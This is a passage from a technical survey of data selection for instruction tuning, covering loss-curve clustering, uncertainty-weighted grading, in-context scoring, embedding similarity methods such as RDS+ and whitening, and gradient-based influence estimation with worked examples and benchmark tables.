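Selecting data with GPT-2 gave roughly a third to two thirds of LLaMA-2's improvement over random selection, and scoring the pool took 8 minutes instead of 161. Selection helped less when the pool's answers were better. With the original Alpaca answers, people preferred the model trained on GPT-2's 5% selection on 50 prompts and the model trained on the full data on 32. With answers written by GPT-4, the counts were 49 and 46. On a far larger and more varied pool, Ivison and colleagues found that both IFD and perplexity did worse than random selection.

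### Loss curves over training

The scores so far measure each example once. But two examples that start with the same loss may behave differently in training, with one loss falling quickly and the other hardly moving. Rescoring during training can capture such changes at extra cost. SmallToLarge, the method of Yang and colleagues, instead records the changes on a small model and uses them to group similar examples:

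1. Train a small model on the pool, or on a sample of it, and record every example's loss at regular intervals.
2. Treat each example's list of losses as a point in space and group nearby points with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The main experiments used 100 clusters.
3. Start with the smallest cluster and work up to the largest. At each one, divide the remaining budget equally among the clusters still to come, including the current one, and draw that many examples at random. If the cluster is too small, take all of it.

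For example, suppose the clusters hold 10, 30 and 200 examples and the budget is 60. The first quota is 20, so the method takes all 10 examples in the smallest cluster. That leaves 50 for the other two clusters, so it takes 25 from each. A random sample would take about 50 of its 60 examples from the largest cluster. SmallToLarge thus balances kinds of example, much as a balanced random sample balances sources, and doesn't rank examples by difficulty.

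Yang and colleagues prove that examples with similar loss curves have similar gradients, so one can substitute for another. The proof assumes that the curves are similar on the small and large models and that the curvature of the loss is bounded.

In the Phi-2 experiment, loss curves from a model with 70 million parameters guided the choice of 50,000 examples:

| Training data | Three tests close to the training data | Three other mathematics tests |
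|---|---|---|
| Random 50,000 | 52.9 | 54.1 |
| SmallToLarge 50,000 | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| All 262,040 | 55.1 | 57.7 |

Training on the selected set roughly matched training on the full dataset, but it took just as long because every run had the same number of steps. The model saw each selected example about 16 times, compared with three times per example in the full dataset. In another experiment, Llama 2 7B trained on half of the data for the usual number of epochs, which halved the training time. It scored 1.4 points above the full-data model on the closer tests and 2.2 points below it on the others.

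Gradients can also show how an example behaves during training. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, attach five separately initialised LoRA adapters to GPT-2 and train them on the pool for two epochs. For each example they measure the length of the gradient, which shows how strongly the example pushes the parameters to change. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

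$$u = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{G_1} \cdot \frac{1}{V_2}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the average gradient lengths in the first and second epochs, and $V_2$ is the variance across the five adapters in the second. A high score means that the adapters learned the example and ended up agreeing about it. This should screen out noise, which a model tends not to learn consistently.

However, the ranking favours examples with small gradients, even though the first factor was meant to remove the effect of scale. If an example's gradients are all twice as long, the first factor stays the same but the variance is four times as large, so the score falls to a quarter.

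Yuan and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 models on selections of 5 to 15% of two versions of Alpaca. These models matched or beat those trained on data chosen at random or by Superfiltering in 19 of 24 comparisons by a judge model, a modest result because the count includes ties. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) objects that loss-based scores can change when the same content is worded differently.

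### Uncertainty about a grade

A model's uncertainty can also refine the grade it gives an example. SelectIT (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) prompts a pretrained model to rate each example from 1 to 5 and takes the most probable digit as the grade. It then multiplies the grade by the average gap between that digit's probability $P$ and the other four digits' probabilities. This gap equals $(5P-1)/4$.

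A grade of 4 with a probability of 0.6 becomes $4 \times 0.5 = 2.0$. A grade of 3 with a probability of 0.9 becomes $3 \times 0.875 \approx 2.6$, so it ranks above the 4 because the model gave it a higher probability. The method repeats this with five wordings of the rating prompt and lowers the score if the results vary. It then averages the scores from LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, weighting each score by model size.

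SelectIT gives the largest model's scores 78% of the weight, so using it to select data for the 7-billion-parameter model is close to using a larger judge model, although Liu and colleagues present it as a way to select data without outside help. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the top 20% of Alpaca-GPT4 (the Alpaca prompts with answers by GPT-4) gave an average benchmark score of 36.2, compared with 34.1 for the full dataset. The main comparison did not include a randomly chosen subset, and later tests that did gave mixed results.

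### Trying an example in context

Language models can learn from an example in the prompt without any change to their parameters. This suggests that the value of training on a candidate can be estimated with little compute by putting it in the prompt as a demonstration and seeing whether the model gets better at other tasks. A method called Nuggets checks whether each candidate helps on each task in a fixed set, and ranks candidates by how often they do.

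Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RICO*, measure the size of the improvement as well. They had noticed that perplexity tends to fall when the prompt gets longer, even if the added text is meaningless. They therefore compare each candidate $T$ with random text $R$ of the same length. For each task $S$ in an assessment set of 1,020 examples, the score is

$$\frac{\text{PPL}(S \mid R) - \text{PPL}(S \mid T)}{\text{PPL}(S)}$$

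and the candidate's overall score is the average across tasks. Scoring all 52,002 Alpaca examples this way would mean testing about 53 million pairs. The researchers instead score a sample and train a classifier to recognise high-scoring examples in the rest of the pool.

They also compared selection methods by training Llama 3.1 8B on 15% of Alpaca. These are average scores on 12 benchmarks:

| Training data | Average score |
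|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 36.80 |
| Full dataset | 37.95 |
| SelectIT | 39.86 |
| Random | 40.52 |
| Superfiltering | 41.02 |
| Nuggets | 41.07 |
| Lowest perplexity | 41.31 |
| RICO | 43.37 |

Training on a random 15% of the data beat training on all of it by 2.6 points, so almost half of RICO's 5.4-point gain came from training on less data. Superfiltering and Nuggets were only about half a point better than random selection. RICO's lead over random selection was larger, but nearly four fifths of it came from two instruction-following tests. Its lead on reasoning tests was 0.2 points.

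Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, reverse the test. For each candidate, they use the most similar example in the pool as the demonstration. The score is the loss on the candidate's answer with the demonstration minus the loss without it. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 1.8 gives a score of +0.3, and a fall to 1.2 gives −0.3. They keep the highest-scoring examples, which the demonstration did not help, and regard these as weaknesses that training could correct. An example with no close match in the pool also tends to score high, which adds variety but may admit odd examples.

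LLaMA-2 7B did better after training on the top 1% of Alpaca (520 examples) than on the full dataset, scoring 1.127 on the win-minus-loss scale used in the Superfiltering table. The evidence that this method beats IFD is less clear. In a direct test with the older LLaMA 7B and 1% of the pool, it scored 1.140 and IFD scored 0.939. At three larger budgets, Jiang and colleagues list scores of 1.211, 1.178 and 1.234 for their method and 0.853, 0.761 and 0.927 for IFD. But these IFD figures are identical to those *Superfiltering* reports for a different comparison, GPT-2's selections against LLaMA-2's, where a score below 1 means that LLaMA-2's IFD selections did better. Against the full dataset, LLaMA-2's IFD selections scored 1.303, 1.330 and 1.294, higher than the new method at all three budgets.

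### Neuron activations

Another way to score an example is by the model's neuron activations, the numbers that units in each layer produce as the model reads it. In *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) start with a few examples of a target ability, such as school mathematics, and measure how the activations change between the first token and the last. In each layer, they find the direction in which these changes vary most. They then score each candidate by how far its own activations point in these directions, add the scores across layers, and keep the top 10%.

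LLaMA-2 7B averaged 36.03 across nine tests when trained on the full Alpaca-GPT4 dataset. Training on a random selection gave 35.69, and selecting by IFD gave 35.68. SelectIT gave 37.16, and the neuron method gave 37.20 when it targeted all five abilities. Targeting only mathematics gave the best result, 37.70, and also raised scores on several tests outside mathematics. SelectIT did better than random selection here but worse than random in the RICO comparison, which used the original Alpaca answers and a newer model. The neuron method has an advantage over methods that aren't given examples of the target ability.

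### Difficult prompts and likely answers

Most of the methods above look for examples that are difficult for the model in some way. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) instead recommends answers to which the model already assigns high probability. The paper argues that fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, and that answers in an unfamiliar style may distort what the model has learned. Its method, GRAPE, collects several answers to each prompt, computes the probability of each under the model to be trained, and keeps the most likely. Ranking answers by their total probability can favour short ones, since each additional token lowers the probability. Averaging the loss over tokens reduces this bias.

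The researchers tested this on 350,400 prompts from the Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 training data, with about three answers per prompt. The scores are benchmark averages:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely answer | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| Random answer | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Most likely answer | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| All answers | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
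| SmallToLarge, same number of examples | 31.7 | 29.6 | 44.7 |

Training on the most likely answers beat training on random ones by 2.5 to 3.8 points, and also beat training on all the answers. SmallToLarge did worse than random selection on two of the three models, but it drew from the whole collection and could choose several answers to one prompt and none to another.

This result is compatible with IFD because the two methods make different choices. IFD ranks whole examples, usually with one answer per prompt, so in practice it selects which prompts to keep, while GRAPE keeps every prompt and selects which answer to use. Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction. Even for a single prompt, the two scores can agree. Suppose answer A has a loss of 0.8 with the prompt and 1.0 without it, while answer B has losses of 1.2 and 2.4. GRAPE would choose A because it is more likely given the prompt.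 A also has the higher IFD, at 0.8 compared with 0.5. If A's loss without the prompt were 2.0, its IFD would be 0.4, and IFD would favor B.

Selecting examples with high perplexity conflicts with selecting answers that fit the model. When each prompt has only one answer, a high loss may mean that the task is difficult or that the answer fits the model badly, and ranking by loss doesn't separate the two. In the RICO comparison, the lowest-perplexity examples did better than random ones and the highest-perplexity examples did worse, as one would expect if fit matters.

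Answers that fit the model well can still be poor training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained base models on answers from an already fine-tuned version of the same model, average scores fell by 4 to 7 points compared with the original training data, which they attribute to a loss of variety in the answers. A likely answer can also be wrong, and in their mathematics and programming experiments they checked the generated answers for correctness before choosing among them. With several answers to each prompt, it is reasonable to remove the wrong ones first, then choose the most likely of the rest, and only then consider dropping prompts that are too easy.

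## Finding data that resembles a target task

A developer who wants a model to be good at a particular task, such as grade-school mathematics, can search the candidate pool for examples that resemble that task. The neuron method did this by comparing activations, but most methods compare the texts more directly. Similarity alone doesn't measure what the model already knows, so these methods depend on having good examples of the target task.

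### The procedure

1. Collect a query set of tens to hundreds of examples from the target task, each with a prompt and a good answer. Keep them out of the test set.
2. Turn every query and every candidate into a vector.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each query and each candidate. With 8 queries and 200,000 candidates, that makes 1.6 million similarities, which takes little time once the vectors exist.
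4. Pick candidates by similarity until the budget is full.

A query set can be very small. Ivison and colleagues used 500 queries for SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, but only 8 for GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems. The 8 were the worked examples in the standard GSM8K prompt. For the programming test HumanEval, they set aside 16 of the 164 problems as queries and tested on the rest.

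The queries themselves can be too few to train on, even when they describe the task well enough to select data for it. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried training Llama 2 7B on the queries. On MMLU and on TyDiQA, which asks questions about passages in several languages, the model did about as well as one trained on a random 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, it scored 2.4 points lower.

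### Matching words

The oldest way to measure similarity is to count shared words. BM25, a formula that Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) set out in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, is still the main word-matching method in search systems, according to *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026). It scores a candidate $d$ against a query $q$ by adding up a contribution from each query word:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_i \text{IDF}_i \cdot \frac{f_i\,(k_1+1)}{f_i+k_1\big(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar{L}\big)}, \qquad \text{IDF}_i=\log\Big(1+\frac{N-n_i+0.5}{n_i+0.5}\Big)$$

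Here $f_i$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs in the candidate, $|d|$ is the candidate's length, $\bar{L}$ is the average length in the pool, $N$ is the number of candidates and $n_i$ is the number that contain word $i$. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) gives typical values of $k_1 = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$.

The first factor gives more weight to rare words. In a pool of 200,000 examples, a word found in 50 of them has a weight of 8.3, while a word found in 190,000 has a weight of 0.05. The second factor limits the effect of repetition. In a candidate of average length, one occurrence of a word counts as 1.0, two count as 1.43 and ten count as 2.17. Longer candidates get less credit for each occurrence, since they contain more words of every kind.

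BM25 takes little compute and needs no neural network, but it improved little on random selection when Xia and colleagues used it to pick 5% of their pool. It beat random selection by 1.1 points on MMLU and 0.9 on BBH, and matched it on TyDiQA. In one case that shows why, BM25 was given a Bengali question about a passage and ranked highest an example that was also in Bengali but had a different task, filling in missing words.

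### Text embeddings

Embeddings can match texts that share a meaning but few words, such as "How do I fix a flat tyre?" and "Repairing a puncture". Developers train embedding models on pairs of related texts, usually for search, but a text that answers a search query well isn't always a good training example.

Ivison and colleagues compared GTR-base, a small embedding model, with NV-Embed-v2, which at the time led a public ranking of embedding models. GTR-base was better for selecting data from a large pool.

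### RDS+

A language model also produces vectors of its own. At each layer it computes a hidden state for every token, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B) that it uses to predict the next token. RDS+, the method that Ivison and colleagues recommend, averages the last layer's hidden states over the whole example, prompt and answer together, and gives later positions more weight:

$$v=\sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{i}{1+2+\dots+L}$$

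For a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. In a long text, the second half gets about three quarters of the total weight. Later hidden states get more weight because each one depends only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last reflects the entire text.

The way hidden states are averaged affects the score. With 10,000 examples picked for each of seven tasks from a pool of 200,000, RDS+ had an average score of 46.4, compared with 45.8 for equal weights and 45.4 for the last token's hidden state alone. Using both the prompt and the answer also helped. Vectors from the answers alone scored 45.1, higher than the 43.2 for prompts alone, even though some answers in the pool are only the letter of a multiple-choice option.

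Xia and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method that used only the last token's hidden state. It scored below random selection on all three of their tests, by 1.5 points on MMLU, 5.9 on TyDiQA and 2.2 on BBH. Using only the last token probably explains only part of this failure, since the last-token version in the later experiment still beat random selection. The two studies also used different data pools and different rules for picking examples.

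### Picking in turns

With several queries, each candidate has several similarities, so selection requires a rule for combining them. The obvious rule is to score each candidate by its highest similarity to any query and keep the top $B$. Round-robin selection instead cycles through the queries in order, picking the remaining candidate most similar to each one, until it has picked $B$ candidates.

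Suppose the target task has two queries, a word problem and a letter of complaint, and the budget is three. The similarities are invented.

| Candidate | Similarity to word problem | Similarity to letter | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: speed of a train | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| B: cost of apples | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| C: filling a tank | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| D: asking for a refund | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
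| E: declining an invitation | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Ranking by best score selects A, B and C, so no example is selected for the letter. Round-robin picking selects A for the word problem, D for the letter, and then B for the word problem. A fourth pick would be E, for the letter. If one candidate were the closest match to both queries, it would be assigned to the first query, and the second would get its next-best match.

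The word problem dominates the first ranking because its similarities are higher throughout. Such differences can come from the kind of text as much as from the quality of the match. Mathematics problems share a narrow vocabulary and format, while requests to a chatbot vary widely. Ivison and colleagues found that the best matches for GSM8K in their pool had higher similarities than the best matches for AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark.

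Round-robin picking gives every query an equal share of the budget, even a query with no good match in the pool. With 8 queries and a budget of 10,000, each query gets 1,250 examples, so one query without good matches can fill an eighth of the training set with poor ones. The rule also doesn't remove near-duplicates, because it can pick two copies of the same example on a query's successive turns.

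To build one dataset for several tasks, Ivison and colleagues scored each candidate for each task by its highest similarity to any of that task's queries. They then cycled through the tasks, each time adding the remaining candidate with the highest similarity score for that task. This kept the tasks balanced and led to an average score of 50.9, compared with 47.9 when they averaged each candidate's similarity scores across tasks and selected the candidates with the highest averages.

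### Pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million

Ivison and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests on a pool of 5.8 million examples, which they built by collecting the source datasets of an existing training mixture, Tulu 2, at full size. They compared nine approaches on this pool and on a random 200,000 examples from it. For each of seven tasks, they selected 10,000 examples, trained Llama 2 7B on them and tested it on that task. These are average scores:

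| Selection method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS (gradients) | 44.2 | not run |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| GTR-base | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Unbalanced random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |

They did not run LESS, which ranks examples by their gradients, on the larger pool because it would have cost too much.

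Only RDS+ and GTR-base improved with the larger pool, even though it contains everything in the smaller one. This is probably because the budget stayed at ten thousand examples, which is the top 5% of the smaller pool but the top 0.2% of the larger one. Stricter selection yields better examples if the score measures something useful, but it also increases the effect of any bias in the score. IFD, for example, strongly favoured ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On the larger pool, this gave a high AlpacaEval score of 44.6 but reduced the SQuAD score to 46.6, compared with 83.6 for an unbalanced random sample.

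The comparison is slightly uneven because RDS+ and the other methods with a query set could choose a different training set for each task, while IFD and perplexity had no information about the target. Each score also comes from a single training run, except for random selection's.

The differences in average score came mostly from one or two tasks. About 85% of RDS+'s improvement came from GSM8K, where its score rose from 20.9 to 33.9, and AlpacaEval, where it rose from 42.3 to 53.5. On MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA, RDS+ beat unbalanced random selection by less than two points even with the larger pool. The gap between the two embedding models came almost entirely from AlpacaEval, where GTR-base scored 43.8 and NV-Embed-v2 scored 10.9. Their averages on the other six tasks were nearly the same.

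Later results also depend heavily on the task. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for four models trained on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from a pool of about 200,000. On TyDiQA, RDS+ with round-robin picking did worse than random selection in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and training-set size. On GSM8K, it beat random selection by 3 to 7 points with both Llama models but did worse at every size with Qwen3-4B, which already scored about 80. Nayak and colleagues found that RDS+ similarity poorly predicts loss on the query set, and that on BBH the lowest loss came from training on examples from the least similar tenth of the pool.

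### One dataset for seven tasks

Most developers want one model that can do many things, so Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples from the larger pool for all seven tasks together. This matches the size of the Tulu 2 mixture, which was put together by hand from the same sources.

| Training data | GSM8K | SQuAD | AlpacaEval | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 35.2 | 89.0 | 45.6 | 50.9 |
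| RDS+ with Arena Hard queries | 36.2 | 81.3 | 59.4 | 50.4 |
| Tulu 2 mixture | 22.7 | 86.9 | 54.4 | 49.5 |
| GTR-base | 32.8 | 88.4 | 35.7 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ with WildChat queries | 24.8 | 87.3 | 39.3 | 47.8 |
| Balanced random | 21.8 | 87.9 | 43.2 | 47.5 |
| IFD | 21.8 | 17.0 | 57.4 | 35.7 |

RDS+ beat the hand-made mixture by 1.4 points, but without the GSM8K test, the hand-made mixture would be slightly ahead. Still, an automatic method using fewer than a thousand queries performed about as well as a mixture that experts had tuned.

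They repeated the experiment with a newer dataset and model, selecting 939,000 of the 4.8 million examples behind Tulu 3 and training Llama 3.1 8B on them. Across the seven tasks, RDS+ averaged 76.1, balanced random selection 74.7, unbalanced random selection 74.6 and the official Tulu 3 model 73.3. Since random selection also beat the official model, only about half of RDS+'s lead over that model is due to its method of choosing examples. None of the tasks tests safety, although about 111,000 examples in the official mixture teach the model to refuse improper requests or resist attempts to get round its safeguards.

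### Queries from outside the target tasks

The results so far depend on knowing the test tasks in advance. Ivison and colleagues also tried two query sets with no examples from the seven tasks. One came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the other from Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions from chatbot users.

When no target examples are available, a general set of demanding questions might serve as queries instead, but results differed between two data pools. On the Tulu 2 pool, Arena Hard queries averaged 50.4, close to the 50.9 for queries from the tasks themselves. WildChat queries averaged 47.8, barely better than a balanced random sample. On the Tulu 3 pool, Arena Hard queries averaged only 67.3, more than 7 points below random selection. They gave the highest AlpacaEval score, 84.5, but only 66.3 on SQuAD and 49.4 on TyDiQA, compared with 90.2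 and 72.1 for ordinary RDS+.

SQuAD and TyDiQA score answers by their word overlap with a short reference answer, so part of the drop in scores may come from a wordier style rather than from wrong answers. Either way, the queries made the model more conversational. A query set for a general-purpose model should have examples of every kind of output that matters, including short and strictly formatted ones.

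### When the search pays for itself

RDS+ has to run a model over the entire pool before it can select anything. For the 4.8 million examples in the Tulu 3 pool, this took 87 hours on an H100 GPU. Training on 10,000 examples takes about half an hour on the same hardware. For a small training set, it would be better to use the selection compute to train on a larger number of randomly chosen examples.

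The compute needed for the search, however, depends on the pool and stays the same as the selection grows. RDS+ gave better scores than balanced random selection at every size Ivison and colleagues tried, and they estimated that it became the better use of compute at about 326,000 selected examples. Training on that selection, which was 6% of the pool, matched training on the full pool. Selections of more than a million examples did better than the full pool.

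Developers can reduce the computation needed in two ways. They can store the vectors and reuse them for other tasks, since only the queries change, or they can compute the vectors with a smaller model. In a test with a pool of 100,000 and eight models to train, the average score was 61.9 with vectors from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, 63.0 with vectors from Llama 2 7B, and 62.4 with vectors from Llama 2 70B. The vectors thus seem to capture general properties of the text, and they need not come from the model being trained.

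### Redundancy in the vectors

RDS+ has since done only about as well as random selection on a large pool. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) selected from the 2 million examples used to train Ling 2.0, a family of language models, and trained a 16-billion-parameter model on the selected data. With 70,000 examples, the model averaged 82.60 on four tests using RDS+ and 82.58 using random selection. The developers of Ling had already balanced this pool across subjects, which makes a random sample harder to beat.

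Shu and colleagues attribute the problem to redundancy in the vectors. They replaced every number in the candidates' vectors with its sign, +1 or −1, and selected data for GSM8K. Accuracy was 87.72, compared with 87.64 for the original vectors, so most of the precision in the vectors makes no difference to selection.

Hidden states also tend to share a large common component, which can hide the differences between them. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so they look almost identical. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

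Whitening corrects this across a whole pool. It subtracts the average vector $\bar e$, rotates the axes so that the remaining variation along each one is uncorrelated with the others, and rescales each axis to have the same variance:

$$\tilde e=(e-\bar e)\,U\Lambda^{-1/2}$$

The columns of $U$ are the directions of variation in the pool, and $\Lambda$ holds the amount of variation in each. Shu and colleagues keep only the 512 or 1,024 directions with the most variation, out of 4,096, then compute cosine similarities and pick in turns as before. Their second method takes hidden states from the last 18 layers of Qwen3-8B, shrinks each with a random projection (multiplication by a matrix of random numbers, which roughly preserves similarities) and joins the results into one vector of the original length.

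| Training data | 70,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.58 | 82.55 |
| RDS+ | 82.60 | 82.28 |
| Several layers joined | 83.26 | 83.31 |
| Whitened vectors | 83.96 | 83.86 |
| Longest answers | 74.24 | 74.53 |
| Full pool of 2 million | 83.25 | 83.25 |

Each figure is an average over five runs. Whitening beat random selection by about 1.3 points at both sizes and also beat the full pool. It used the same Llama 2 7B hidden states as RDS+, so the gain came from processing them differently. Part of the lead may be luck, because the researchers tried both 512 and 1,024 directions and reported the better result. They left open whether the methods work as well for smaller models.

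## Estimating an example's influence from gradients

Gradient methods estimate an example's influence, which is how much training on it would change the loss on a query example. Unlike similarity scores, these estimates depend on what the model has already learned. The methods differ mainly in how much of the training process the estimate takes into account.

### Leave-one-out retraining

The direct way to measure influence is to train the model twice, once with the example and once without it, and compare the two losses on the query. For 270,000 candidates, this would take more than 270,000 training runs. At half an hour per 10,000 examples, about the speed of an H100 training Llama 2 7B, those runs would take one GPU about 400 years.

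The results would also be noisy. Two runs that differ only in the order of their examples end with slightly different losses, and removing one example in 270,000 usually changes the loss by less than that. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) add in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that leave-one-out comparisons fail on duplicates. Removing one of two copies changes almost nothing, so each copy appears to have almost no influence even if the pair has a lot.

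### The influence function

An influence function estimates the outcome of retraining from a single trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the idea from statistics. Write $g_z$ for the gradient of the loss on a training example $z$, and $g_q$ for the gradient on a query $q$. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which shows how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The derivation goes as follows:

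1. Start at the parameters that minimise the average training loss, where its gradient is zero. Give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the minimum moves by some amount $\Delta$.
2. At the new minimum the total gradient is zero again. Moving by $\Delta$ changes the gradient of the average loss by about $H\Delta$, so $H\Delta + \epsilon g_z = 0$, which gives $\Delta = -\epsilon H^{-1} g_z$.
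3. The loss on the query changes by about $g_q^\top \Delta$, so

$$\text{change in query loss} \approx -\epsilon\, g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

Adding a copy of $z$ to a set of $n$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/n$, and removing one corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. Selection only needs a ranking, so one can score each candidate by $g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$, where higher is better.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. If moving the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on $z$ would sharply raise the loss on other examples, $z$ will have little lasting effect. Leaving out the Hessian can give the estimated influence the wrong sign. Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and estimated influences on a test image of a 7. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help, although many of them did harm.

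The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), and that training has reached that point. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple digit classifier that fits these assumptions. They removed the 500 most influential examples one at a time, retraining after each removal, and the changes in loss closely matched the predictions. The assumptions don't hold for language models, because their loss is not convex and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum.

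The Hessian's size is another obstacle, with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating $H^{-1}g_q$ with repeated Hessian-vector products, each of which takes only about as much computation as a gradient. One can then reuse the resulting vector for every candidate, so each needs only its own gradient and a dot product. The approximation can still take thousands of Hessian-vector products per query.

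### Influence functions for large language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous largest had 300 million. The paper replaced $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, approximates $H$ but never has negative curvature. The damping term $\lambda$ ensures that the inverse exists even where the loss is flat.

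With this replacement, the formula approximates the effect of lowering the loss on $z$ while a penalty keeps the parameters, and the model's outputs on other training data, close to what they were. It no longer approximates full retraining, so Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations of what a model has learned.

They computed the inverse with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its part of $G$ has about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC describes this part with two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It then adds a correction factor for each weight. In tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older repeated-product method and orders of magnitude faster.

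Computing the candidates' gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would still take as much compute as pretraining, so the researchers searched only part of it. They also compressed the query vectors until hundreds fitted in memory, which let them compute each training gradient once and compare it with every query. Fine-tuning pools are far smaller, so computing gradients for a whole pool is practical.

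### TracIn

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, needs no Hessian. It follows the query loss through training, one step at a time. If the model takes a step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, the parameters change by $-\eta g_z$. For a small step, the loss on the query becomes

$$\ell(\theta - \eta g_z; q) \approx \ell(\theta; q) - \eta\, g_q \cdot g_z$$

The step therefore lowers the query loss if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposite directions. An example's influence is the sum of its effects over all the steps that used it. If one measured the exact change in loss at every step, the influences of all the training examples would add up to the total fall in query loss during training.

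Saving the model after every step is impractical, so the usual version adds up dot products at a few saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla\ell(\theta_i; z) \cdot \nabla\ell(\theta_i; q)$$

This formula also works for an example the model has never trained on. It then estimates what a step on that example would have done at each checkpoint, which is the information needed to select data.

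Garima and colleagues originally used TracIn to find wrong labels, since a mislabelled example tends to have a large influence on its own loss. They deliberately mislabelled 10% of an image dataset and ranked the examples by this self-influence. The top fifth of the ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, while the top fifth of a ranking by an influence function contained less than half. Both methods used only the network's last layer in this test.

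In a small digit classifier, the estimated change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. Scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training were closer to the step-by-step calculation than scores from the final checkpoint, because gradients shrink as the loss levels off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

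*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the exact form of TracIn assumes plain gradient descent on one example per step, which is unrealistic. Larger batches are easy to handle because a batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so the estimate can be split among the examples in the same way. A different optimiser changes the direction of each step, so the formula needs adjusting.

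### How curvature can reverse a ranking

Suppose the query gradient is $(1,1)$, and candidates A and B have gradients $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The dot products are 2 for A and 1 for B, so TracIn with one checkpoint ranks A higher. Suppose also that the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the first axis as along the second, so that $H$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the first component of each candidate's gradient by 10. A's score falls to 0.2 while B's stays at 1, so the influence function ranks B higher.

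The two methods disagree because they estimate influence over different lengths of training. The table shows how much the query loss falls, per unit of extra weight on each candidate, if training starts at the minimum and takes steps of size 0.05.

| Training steps | Fall in query loss from A | Fall in query loss from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.185 |
| 5 | 0.194 | 0.226 |
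| 20 | 0.200 | 0.642 |
| No limit | 0.200 | 1.000 |

After one step, A is twice as good as B, as the dot products predict. But A pushes the parameters in a steep direction, where the other training examples soon stop the movement. B's effect keeps growing and overtakes A's at the fifth step. Damping with $\lambda$ above 8 reverses the order again, so the influence function also ranks A above B.

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in real networks. The researchers trained finished models further, with and without each of 50 to 100 examples, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Dot products agreed well with the measured effects at first, but less well as training went on. Influence functions agreed more steadily, but never as well as dot products did at their best. For an image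 classifier and a text classifier, agreement was much lower with every method.

### LESS

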